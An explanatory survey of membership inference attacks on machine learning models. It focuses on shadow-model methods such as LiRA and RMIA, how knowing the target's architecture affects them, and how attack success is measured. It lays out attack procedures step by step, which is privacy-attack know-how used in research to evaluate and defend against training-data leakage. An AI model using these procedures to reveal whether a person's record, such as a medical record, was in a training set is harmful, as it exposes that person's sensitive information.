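# Knowledge of the Target's Architecture in Shadow-Model Attacks on Machine Learning Systems

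## Membership inference, shadow models and the attacker's assumed knowledge

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a particular record, such as a patient's file or a photograph, and tries to work out whether it was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker examines the model's answers, because a model tends to respond slightly differently to records it was trained on than to new ones. Many of the strongest attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains on known data to imitate the model under attack, called the target model. Imitating the target is easier for an attacker who knows its architecture, meaning the type of model and how its layers connect. Most published tests assume the attacker has this knowledge and copy the architecture exactly. Real attackers may not have it, since a company can sell access to a model without disclosing its architecture.

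### What membership can reveal

Membership inference was applied to genetic data before it was used against machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that a statistical comparison could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of the material. Genetics databases at the time openly published group-level figures from disease studies, so an outsider who had someone's genotype might be able to tell that the person was in the patient group. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access even to aggregate genotype frequencies from the studies they funded, as Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) recount in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*. Some scientists thought this came too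 late, while others called it a heavy-handed response to a minimal risk.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, extended the question to trained models and invented the shadow-model technique. In their example of harm, a model for a particular disease, perhaps one that recommends a dose of medicine, is trained on clinical records. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point to a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Membership in that model's training data reveals that a person has been diagnosed with cancer. If a model is trained on the general population, membership may reveal nothing sensitive.

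Membership inference is a narrower concern than the general one that models reveal things about people. Suppose a model learns a link between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition. That link holds for everyone with the trait, including people whose data the developer never saw, and Shokri and colleagues argue that no developer of a useful model can prevent such inferences. They set out to measure the extra exposure a person faces from being in the training data.

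Researchers disagree about how often that exposure does real damage. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) distinguish two routes to harm: the record may contain a confidential attribute, or the dataset may itself come from a confidential setting such as an addiction clinic. They argue that an attacker trying to infer an attribute faces a dilemma. If the training data covers only part of a population, the record could belong to someone else with the same known features, so the inference is deniable. If the data covers the whole population, everyone is a member and the attack reveals nothing new. This argument is strongest against an attacker who knows a few facts about a person and hopes to learn another, and weaker against one who holds a complete and distinctive record and wants to know whether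 it was in the clinic's dataset.

### Why a model answers differently on its training data

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes in a record and returns a probability, also called a confidence value, for each possible class. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce its error on the training records. The model therefore tends to give a training record's correct label more confidence than it would have if it had not been trained on that record. When a model does much better on its training data than on new data, it has overfitted, and this difference in confidence becomes easy to spot.

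Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, measured how strong the effect is. They trained image classifiers with one fixed architecture and attacked them with the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), a later shadow-model method. A model trained on unaltered images classified 100% of its training images and 76.55% of new ones correctly, and the attack identified 19.56% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. When they instead trained a model on randomly cropped, mirrored and otherwise altered copies of the images, its accuracy on new images rose to 89.15%. The attack then identified only 0.18% of members, hardly better than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

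However, a model that generalises well can still expose some of its training records. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) examined models that had not overfitted and found that the exposed records were often outliers within their class, noisy or hard to classify. This is probably because a model can classify a typical record correctly from the many similar ones in its training data, even if it never saw that record, but can classify an unusual one correctly only by having trained on it.

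The model's structure also affects how much it leaks. Shokri and colleagues found that more overfitting meant more leakage only among models of the same type. A model built by Google's training service leaked more than an Amazon-built one that had overfitted more. They concluded that models with different structures retain different amounts of information about their training records. If so, an attacker whose shadow model differs in structure from the target may learn to look for the wrong signs of membership.

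### The original procedure, step by step

The simplest attack needs no shadow models. The attacker computes the target's loss on a record, which measures how far its prediction is from the correct label, and infers membership if the loss falls below a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because an outsider has no confirmed members of the target's training data to test it on. Shokri and colleagues got round this by building shadow models whose training records the outsider knows.

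1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data. Real records from the same population are best. Failing those, the attacker can generate records from published statistics about the population, or use a noisy version of the real data. The attacker can also use the target itself as a guide: start with a random record, alter some of its features, keep the changes that raise the target's confidence in a chosen class, and stop when that confidence is high enough. On a dataset of shopping histories this search took 156 queries per record on average. It may fail for something like high-resolution images, where there are too many possible inputs to search.

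2. The attacker trains the shadow models, each on its own sample of this data, and holds back a second sample of the same size. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. More of them make the attack more accurate and more expensive.

3. The attacker queries every shadow model with the records it trained on and with the records held back. The outputs on the former get the label "in" and the outputs on the latter the label "out".

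4. The attacker trains an attack classifier on these labelled outputs. It receives a record's true class and the list of confidence values, and learns to predict "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack classifier for each class, because a model's outputs look different from one class to another.

5. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target and passes the target's output to the attack classifier, which returns a probability that the record was in the training data.

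When the attacker generates data by searching for records that the target classifies with high confidence, both the "in" and "out" examples are such records. The attack classifier therefore can't treat high confidence alone as a sign of membership, and must learn to distinguish high-confidence outputs for members from those for non-members. It learns this only from the shadow models, and no step in the procedure checks it against known members of the target's data, so it works to the extent that the target and the shadow models respond similarly to their own training records. The attack's success thus depends largely on the second step, and on the knowledge the attacker needs to carry it out.

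### Two ways to obtain a faithful imitation

Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker either knows the target model's type, architecture and training algorithm, or can use the training oracle, meaning the service that trained the target for its owner. In the second case, the attacker does not know "a priori the model's structure or meta-parameters". They tested both cases, building the target networks themselves for standard image datasets and, for most of the other data, using commercial services from Google and Amazon that concealed what they built. The attack also worked on the models these services trained.

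The procedure requires a way to produce models that behave like the target, and knowing the target's architecture provides one. The oracle offers a similar training process but does not guarantee the same structure, because the service may choose a type of model to suit the data a customer uploads. It is also available only if the target's owner used a service open to others, so an attacker would have no oracle for a model that a hospital trained on its own machines.

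Later papers often repeat only the first alternative. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) list "knowledge of the target model structure" among the assumptions of earlier attacks, and their table comparing attackers marks it as something the method of Shokri and colleagues needs. Their introduction explains that Shokri and colleagues obtained matching structures by using the same service again, but the table leaves this out. By the time of Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, the field had a "standard" threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Bai and colleagues trace it to a 2019 paper by Sablayrolles and others. Its attacker knows the data distribution, the training procedure, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning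 rate and the number of passes over the data. Bai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture in all four of the shadow-model attacks they compare. One of the four is the attack by Salem and colleagues, who had presented it as not needing that knowledge.

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), a study of methods for removing a record's influence from a trained model, follows earlier work in giving the shadow models the target's architecture. It describes this choice as assuming that the adversary knows the architecture beforehand. It also notes that membership inference works when the architectures differ, and that it copies the target's to test against a worst case. Without that note, a reader could conclude that keeping the architecture secret is enough to block the attack, although the original shadow-model paper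 had already described a way around such secrecy.

### Five kinds of knowledge

"Knowing the model" can mean at least five things, and a shadow-model attack uses four of them.

| Kind of knowledge | What it consists of | Use in a shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The values that training gave to the numbers inside the target | None; each shadow model gets weights of its own |
| Architecture | Type of model, layers, widths, connections | Choosing the structure of the shadow models |
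| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and similar settings | Training the shadow models |
| Training data distribution | The population that the target's records came from | Collecting data for the shadow models |
| Output format | Whether the target returns all its confidence values, a few of them or only a label | Designing the attack classifier's input |

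An attacker can have any of these without the others, and each affects the attack differently. Rahmani and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied only whether the attacker knew how the target's developer had altered the training images. When the target was trained with a single standard recipe, that knowledge made the attack up to five times as effective. When the target was trained with every technique at once, shadow models that copied the recipe did worse than plain ones, which the researchers attributed to the randomness that so many alterations introduce. Errors about the data can weaken the attack only modestly. When Shokri and colleagues replaced a fifth of the features in their shadow data on people's movements with random values, precision (the share of records identified as training data that actually were) fell from 0.678 to 0.613. The output format can matter a lot.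 In one of their tests on shopping records, the attack was right 92% of the time, and it did just as well when the target returned only its three highest confidence values. When the target returned only a label, the figure fell to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Knowing a model's architecture is different from having "white-box" access, which in this literature means seeing the weights. The design of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, is public, but only a particular hospital and anyone it shares them with know the weights of its ResNet-18. Two networks of the same design trained on different patients have different weights, and any trace of a patient is in those weights.

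Definitions of "black-box" differ. The US standards body NIST (2025) reserves the term for attackers with minimal knowledge or none, and calls an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters (weights) "gray-box". Specialists in membership inference tend to call an attacker black-box if they lack the weights, whatever else they know. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who can obtain the target's output probabilities but not its parameters. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) applies the term to an attacker who can approximate the target's architecture and hyperparameters, whom NIST would call gray-box. In a paper on membership inference, it is safest to take "black-box" to mean only that the attacker sends inputs and reads outputs,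 and to look elsewhere in the paper for what the attacker knows about the architecture.

Seeing the weights seems to add little to an attack. Jebreel and Sánchez, drawing on earlier comparisons, report that black-box attacks do nearly as well as white-box ones, because the best single clue to membership is the loss on the record, which an attacker can compute from the confidence values and the correct label. Bai and colleagues found an exception on a set of medical images, where a white-box attack beat the others once there were many training examples per class. But that attack also assumed access to every training record except the one in question, so the result does not show how much the weights alone helped.

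### Measuring how well an attack works

Researchers usually test an attack as a game. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a tester trains a model on a random sample, flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from inside or outside that sample, and asks the attacker which it was. Over many rounds, the tester counts the members the attacker correctly identifies (true positives) and the non-members it mistakes for members (false positives).

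Several measures come from these counts. Precision, as above, is the share of accusations that are correct. Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of all members that the attacker finds. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly accuses. Most attacks give each record a score and accuse every record above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. TPR at low FPR is the share of members the attacker finds when the threshold is strict enough to accuse only, say, 0.1% of non-members, which corresponds to a point near the left edge of the curve.

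Suppose two hypothetical attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The broad attack labels 600 members and 400 non-members as members. The conservative attack labels 50 members and one non-member as members.

| Measure | Broad attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 98% |
| Recall (TPR) | 60% | 5% |
| FPR | 40% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 52% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.52 |
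| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.15% | 5% |

(Each attack here answers only yes or no, so the AUC counts ties as half. The broad attack can get down to an FPR of 0.1% only by acting on a random one in 400 of its accusations, which leaves it with 1.5 members on average.)

The broad attack has better accuracy and AUC, but its user has no good reason to believe any particular accusation, while the cautious attack exposes 50 people almost beyond doubt. Carlini and colleagues showed that real attacks behave this way. The simple loss attack had an accuracy of 60% against an image classifier that was right on 92% of new images, but it found no members at an FPR of 0.1%. Accuracy treats a missed member and a false accusation as equally bad, and AUC averages over thresholds so loose that no attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues therefore urged researchers to report TPR at low FPR, and many now do.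 They preferred it to precision because precision depends on how common members are among the people an attacker might ask about, which is often unknown.

That independence has a cost, because an attacker in the real world does face some particular proportion of members. Jebreel and colleagues use a formula that puts the proportion, p, back in:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If one person in ten is a member, the cautious attack's precision falls from 98% to 85%, and the broad attack's from 60% to 14%. If one in a hundred is, the cautious attack's precision falls to about a third. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% precision to call an inference reliable, so an attack with an alarming TPR at low FPR can still fall short of that threshold.

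How an attack is measured also affects what researchers can learn about the importance of knowing the target's architecture. Shokri and colleagues and Salem and colleagues reported precision and recall on equal numbers of members and non-members. An attack using shadow models with the wrong architecture could score almost as well on those measures and still lose most of the few very confident identifications that count at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so findings on precision and recall do not carry over to low false-positive rates, or the reverse.

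Knolle and colleagues object to any metric that pools all records, including TPR at low FPR. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 target models on random subsets of the patients and measured, for each record, how well an attack could distinguish the models trained on it from the rest. The pooled results were close to guessing, but the attack succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients. This group grew with model size. On a set of skin images, no record had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a much larger one. These per-record results measure how exposed a record is over many retrainings, not how well one attack works on one deployed model.

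## How shadow models are matched to a target, and what a mismatch does

The original shadow-model attack applies the same test to every record in a class, although some records are much easier to classify than others. High confidence is stronger evidence of membership for a blurred, oddly lit photograph of a truck than for a clear one. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2021, therefore compares the target's confidence in a record with the confidence that shadow models have in that same record. It has become the standard shadow-model attack, and researchers usually build later attacks on it or compare them with it.

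### LiRA step by step

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random subsets of data from the target's population, arranged so that each record of interest falls in half of the subsets. The shadow models that trained on a record are its IN models, and the others are its OUT models. One set of shadow models can serve for many records.

2. The attacker queries every shadow model with the record, notes its confidence p in the correct label, and converts p to the logit scale: log(p/(1 − p)). A confidence of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2 and 98.2% becomes about 4. Raw confidences bunch up near 100%, where 99% and 99.99% look almost the same. Their logits, 4.6 and 9.2, are far apart. Across many models, the logits for one record also roughly follow a Gaussian (bell curve), while the raw confidences do not.

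3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the IN models' logits and another to the OUT models' logits. Each needs only a mean and a variance, so the attacker estimates four numbers per record.

4. The attacker queries the target with the record and computes the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the IN curve at the target's logit divided by the height of the OUT curve there. A ratio of 65 means that a model trained on the record is 65 times as likely to produce this logit as a model that was not.

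5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, chosen to keep false positives rare, the attacker declares the record a member.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same logit can find more members at a given false positive rate, provided the two curves are the target's true ones. An attacker never has the true curves, because the developer trained the target only once, either with the record or without it, and so the target yields a single logit. The attacker therefore has to estimate both curves from shadow models.

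The drawback of this online form of the attack is that the attacker must know which records to test before training the IN models. The offline form uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It measures how unusual the target's logit would be for a non-member, and flags the record if, say, only one non-member logit in 1,000 would be as high. Carlini and colleagues found that, with the same number of shadow models, the offline form caught at most 20% fewer members than the online form at 0.1% FPR.

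Their best-known result is for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With 256 shadow models, LiRA had a TPR of 8.4% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 0.3% for the original shadow-model attack under the same conditions. They also measured what each part of the method contributed. Replacing the simple attack's single loss threshold with a separate threshold for each record raised the TPR from zero to 1.7%. The logit scale and Gaussian curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying with mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

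Training more than 64 shadow models improved the attack only slightly, and 1,024 models did no better than 256. With fewer than 64, the attack weakened quickly because there were too few logits to estimate each record's variance. Estimating one variance for all members and one for all non-members worked better in that case.

The 8.4% figure depends on how the developer trained the target. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 attack, also with 256 shadow models, and found a TPR of 10.3% against a conventionally trained network. Stronger measures against overfitting lowered the TPR to 2.7%, and starting from a model already trained on other images lowered it to 0.5%. The models with lower TPRs were also more accurate.

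### What the attacker matches

Shadow models estimate the confidence the target would have in a record if its developer had trained it again, with or without that record. Nobody can observe this confidence, so anything about the target's training that affects it is worth copying in the shadow models.

| Property | What the attacker copies | How it affects confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type of network and how its layers connect | Makes some records easier to classify than others |
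| Size | Number and width of layers | Larger networks can fit individual records more closely |
| Optimizer | The rule for updating the weights | Influences which of many possible solutions training reaches |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes | More passes tend to raise confidence in training records |
| Data augmentation | Cropping, mirroring and other alterations of training images | Reduces overfitting, and tells the attacker which altered copies to query |
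| Pretrained base | The existing model that the developer trained further | Determines what the target could do before it trained on the sensitive records |
| Data distribution | The population the records come from | Determines how unusual a given record is |

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Carlini and colleagues, guessing the target's data augmentation correctly helped the attacker most. The choice of optimizer hardly mattered, and using a similar architecture instead of the same one weakened the attack only slightly. Shadow models trained on images from the same source worked just as well when none of those images overlapped with the target's training data, but images from a different source lowered the true-positive rate.

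A shadow model can be good at the target's task and still be a poor match for the target. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that a developer had fine-tuned, meaning trained further from a pretrained base. When an attacker who did not know the hyperparameters chose the ones that made the shadow models most accurate, the attack was much weaker than with the true hyperparameters, even though the developer presumably chose them that way. Choosing the ones that made the shadow models' losses most resemble the target's worked almost as well as knowing the true ones. LiRA depends on a model's confidence about a particular record, which can differ between two models with the same overall accuracy.

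Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion while looking for ways to make extra shadow models with little computation. They made the extra models by copying ones they had already trained and disabling random weights. The less the copies' outputs overlapped with the target's, the worse LiRA performed. Copies with only slight damage were so similar to the originals that they added almost no information. Good shadow models resemble the target on average but vary among themselves as much as the target would if its developer trained it repeatedly on fresh samples of data.

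### A worked example

Suppose the target's logit for a certain record would follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, written N(2,1), if the record were not in its training data, and N(4,1) if it were. The typical confidence is then 88% for a non-member and 98% for a member.

An attacker using offline LiRA wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a Gaussian, one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. With accurate shadow models, the non-member mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the threshold is 2 + 3.09 = 5.09. That threshold is 1.09 standard deviations above the member mean of 4, so about 14% of members' logits exceed it.

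An attacker who guesses the architecture wrongly might choose a weaker network, which is less confident about records it has not trained on and has an OUT mean of 1, or a stronger network with an OUT mean of 3. In either case, the attacker adds 3.09 to the shadow models' mean.

| OUT mean of the shadow models | Threshold | True FPR | True TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 5.09 | 0.1% | 14% |
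| 1 (too low) | 4.09 | 1.8% | 46% |
| 3 (too high) | 6.09 | 0.002% | 1.8% |

With the weaker network, the attacker finds more members but wrongly flags 18 times as many non-members as intended. If one person in ten is a member, precision falls from 94% to 74%. With the stronger network, the attacker flags almost no non-members but also misses most of the members it would otherwise have found. The attacker cannot tell which row applies by testing the shadow models on one another, because each family meets the intended 0.1% false-positive rate on its own models.

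The online form has the same problem. With the true curves, a logit of 5.09 gives a likelihood ratio of about 65. If the shadow models' IN and OUT means are both too low by 1, the same logit gives a ratio of about 480, which makes the attacker far too confident.

Shadow models can also have the right mean but the wrong spread. If their logits have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 4.47 and the true false positive rate rises to almost 0.7%. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause of too little spread that can arise even with the correct architecture. Researchers usually draw the training data for all their models from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time. The training sets overlap heavily, so the models vary less than they would with independent samples. The variance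 due to the choice of training records is multiplied by 1 − N/M, where N is the sample size and M the pool size. When each sample is half the pool, this variance is halved, and records look more exposed than they are.

### Threshold errors and ranking errors

In the example, every shadow model was off by the same amount. If that is true for all records, the attacker's list of records, from most to least suspicious, stays in the same order and only the cut-off is wrong. This is a threshold error. (The order stays exactly the same only if all records have the same spread. If they do not, a shift of 1 matters more for a record whose logits vary little.)

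Most published tests cannot detect threshold errors because researchers know which records were in the target's training data and can read the TPR at exactly 0.1% FPR off the ROC curve. Carlini and colleagues did this, but Jebreel and Sánchez object that an outside attacker could not. The two instead set thresholds using only the other shadow models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. On CIFAR-10 models with stronger protection against overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, about 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets. Precision averaged 91% when one in ten records was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was. All of these shadow models had the target's architecture, so even a perfect architecture match does not guarantee a good threshold.

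The shadow models' errors do more damage when they differ from record to record. One architecture may do well on dark photographs and another poorly, while both do equally well on bright ones. Suppose the true OUT mean is 1 for record A and 3 for record B, but the shadow models estimate both as 2. As before, training on either record raises its logit by 2 on average.

If the target's logit is 4.5 for A and 5 for B, then A is 3.5 standard deviations above its typical value as a non-member, while B is only 2 standard deviations above its own. A is therefore much more likely to be a member. But the attacker uses 2 as the typical non-member value for both records, and so ranks B first. Moving the threshold cannot correct the order.

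It can only change how many false accusations the attacker makes. At the threshold of 5.09, the false positive rate is 1.8% for B and almost zero for A, which averages to 0.9%. Raising the threshold to 5.88 brings the average back to 0.1%. The attacker then identifies B in 19% of the cases where it is a member and A in 0.2%. The average true positive rate is 9.6%, down from 14% with accurate shadow models.

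The average also doesn't show that the false accusations now fall almost entirely on B. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the overall FPR at a fixed threshold is always the average of the records' individual rates, which can be very different. They show that these rates differ in online LiRA even without a mismatch, because a given likelihood ratio can be common among non-member scores for one record and rare for another. Offline LiRA avoids the problem by measuring each logit in standard deviations from that record's own OUT mean, but this works only if the shadow models estimate that mean and standard deviation accurately.

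With many records, the loss can be larger. Jälkö and colleagues give formulas for the case where the IN and OUT curves have equal variance. Here d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x:

TPR at 0.1% FPR = Φ(d − 3.09)

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

With d = 2, as in the example, the TPR is 14% and the AUC is 0.92. Suppose the shadow models' estimates of the OUT mean are correct on average but have a random error for each record, with a standard deviation of 1. These errors add to the natural variation in the logits, so the standard deviation across all records rises from 1 to √2, and d falls to 1.41. The AUC drops to 0.84, which still suggests a strong attack, but the TPR drops to 4.7%, so the attack loses two-thirds of its confident identifications.

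### What known non-members can repair

An attacker can often correct a threshold error using records that cannot have been in the target's training data, such as photographs taken after the developer released the model. In the example with an OUT mean of 1, the attacker queries the target with these known non-members and finds that its logits average 1 higher than the shadow models' logits. Adding 1 to the threshold brings it back to 5.09.

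This takes few records if the curves are Gaussian. With 100 known non-members, the estimate of the shift has a standard error of 0.1, and an error of that size leaves the true FPR between about 0.07% and 0.14%. An attacker who does not want to assume a Gaussian shape needs many more records, because only one non-member in 1,000 should exceed the threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) avoids the Gaussian assumption. It compares each record with a calibration set of known non-members and calculates what share of them look at least as much like members as the record does. The attack flags the record if that share is small enough, which keeps the proportion of non-members it wrongly flags below a chosen limit.

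The known non-members have to resemble the records being tested, and recent ones may not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, point to studies that used text from after a language model's training cutoff as non-members and reported AUCs of around 0.8. Newer text differs from older text regardless of membership, so those attacks may have partly been detecting when the text was written. A threshold set with newer text could be wrong for older non-members.

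Known non-members generally cannot correct a ranking error. The shadow models' errors are +1 for record A and −1 for record B, so the average correction is zero. To correct A alone, the attacker would need to know the target's logit for A if A were not a member. But the target gives only one logit for A, and the attacker is still trying to find out whether it is high because A is a member or because A is easy for this architecture.

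Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, use no shadow models. They query the target with images that closely resemble the one being tested but were not in the target's training data, and use those logits in place of the OUT models' logits. Since all the logits come from the target, the attacker does not have to guess its architecture. The similar images came from a held-out set or were variations of the original made with an image generator.

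It is difficult to choose how similar the images should be to the record. Images that are too different provide little information about it. If the images are too similar and the record is a member, the target is unusually confident about them as well, which shrinks the difference the attacker is looking for. In tests on 500 deliberately mislabelled images, which are easier to detect than ordinary ones, the method closed much of the gap to attacks with shadow models and clearly beat an earlier method that also trained no extra models.

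### The cost of training matched models

Each shadow model takes about as much computation to train as the target. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 of them one after another would take about a day. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) say a single LiRA run on CIFAR-10 with the official code takes around six days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They add that many researchers save time by running LiRA with only 64 or 128 shadow models, which makes those researchers' new attacks look better by comparison.

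An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture has to train a set of shadow models for each candidate. If the attacker has narrowed the target down to five possible architectures and trains 64 shadow models of each, the total is 320.

Shadow models for large language models are usually too expensive to train. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, to test LiRA at a larger scale. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Going from one shadow model to eight improved the AUC by 13.3%, while going from 128 to 256 improved it by 0.2%. Even with 128 shadow models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over the data.

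One way to reduce computation is to use an attack that needs fewer shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) introduced RMIA, which works with one or two. RMIA divides the target's confidence in a record by the shadow models' average confidence, does the same for many random records from the population, and checks how often the record in question has the higher ratio. With a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, its AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. Comparing records also offers some protection against mismatch, because if the shadow models underestimate the target's confidence in every record by the same factor, that factor cancels out, although errors that differ between records remain.

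In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, Brännvall (2026) disputes the finding by Zarifzadeh and colleagues that RMIA beats LiRA however many shadow models are used. He shows that the simplest form of RMIA and LiRA are two ends of one family of attacks, which differ in how many numbers they estimate for each record. In tests on 12 combinations of dataset and network, the simpler attacks found more members at low false positive rates with eight shadow models, while LiRA found more with 254, and the order reversed at around 32 to 64. He also proposes a version of LiRA that starts from a variance shared by all records and moves towards each record's own variance as the number of shadow models grows. In the offline setting, this version beat LiRA on 10 of the 12 combinations.

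Another approach is to train each shadow model with less compute. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai and colleagues train many at once as parts of one large network. Each layer has several interchangeable blocks, and any path through one block per layer works as a complete shadow model, so four layers of four blocks contain 256 models. For a large image network on CIFAR-100, this cut the time to prepare a full LiRA attack from 154 hours to 14.5, while the TPR at 1% FPR fell only from 50% to 48%. But the attacker has to know the target's architecture and rebuild it in this form, and the method may do worse when the attacker has little data.

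Du and colleagues instead train a small number of models to reproduce the target's outputs, a form of distillation. They report better results than LiRA with less than 5% of the computation.

Developers can also use the model's weights, which they hold, to estimate leakage. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) consider secure research facilities that have to check many models for leaks before releasing them. Preen and Smith computed simple statistics from the weights of fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, and compared them with LiRA results from 64 shadow models. The statistics were better than the gap between training and test accuracy at predicting which networks leaked most. A facility could use them to decide which models need a full LiRA test, although they do not identify which individual records are exposed.

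## The case for assuming the attacker knows the architecture

Researchers who let the attacker copy the target's architecture often justify this with a rule from cryptography that a system's security should be judged as if the enemy already had its design. They argue that a developer cannot count on an architecture staying secret, and that testing against a poorly informed attacker can make a leaky model look safe.

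### Kerckhoffs's principle

The rule goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant its tables, codebooks and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change, still had to be secret.

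Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can rely on a secret method, but an army needs a method that many officers can use indefinitely. If too many people hold the codebook, the enemy may capture it from any of them in battle, even if nobody is a traitor. He wanted the French army to adopt only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws the more general lesson that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

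The American mathematician Claude Shannon later built the same assumption into a mathematical theory of ciphers. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) calls it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy will eventually find out how a system works. Shannon also answered critics who pointed out that a codebreaker often does not know the type of cipher. The codebreaker can treat the type as part of the key and give each possible type a probability.

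The same reasoning suggests that a hidden architecture offers little protection. If an attacker thinks five architectures are equally likely, hiding the right one adds log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, to what the attacker has to find out, while modern encryption keys usually have at least 128 bits. However, a codebreaker can recognize the right key because it makes the message readable, whereas an attacker who trains shadow models with all five architectures needs some other way to tell which set best matches the target.

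### From ciphers to machine learning

Machine-learning researchers adopted the principle while studying other attacks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which covers a type of classifier popular before deep networks, warns that testing only against uninformed attackers amounts to "security through obscurity", meaning protection that lasts only as long as the attacker stays ignorant. Researchers therefore often assumed that the attacker knew at least the learning algorithm and the features it used.

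*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. It advises testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works, even if the attacker has only black-box access. A defence may keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Adding the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can work out the numbers by comparing actual outputs with expected ones.

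A leaked architecture is hard to replace, because the developer has to train a new model with a different design, which may be less accurate. The architecture may also be hard to keep secret, because an attacker might be able to infer it from the model's answers.

Some defences follow Kerckhoffs more literally. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a classifier with a component that depends on a secret key. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can see the classifier's output for any input, but does not have the key.

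An ordinary model under a membership inference attack has no such key. The secret is whose records were in the training data, and a patient cannot replace a medical history after it leaks. The principle is therefore a reason not to rely on a hidden architecture, but it does not give the developer a better secret to rely on instead.

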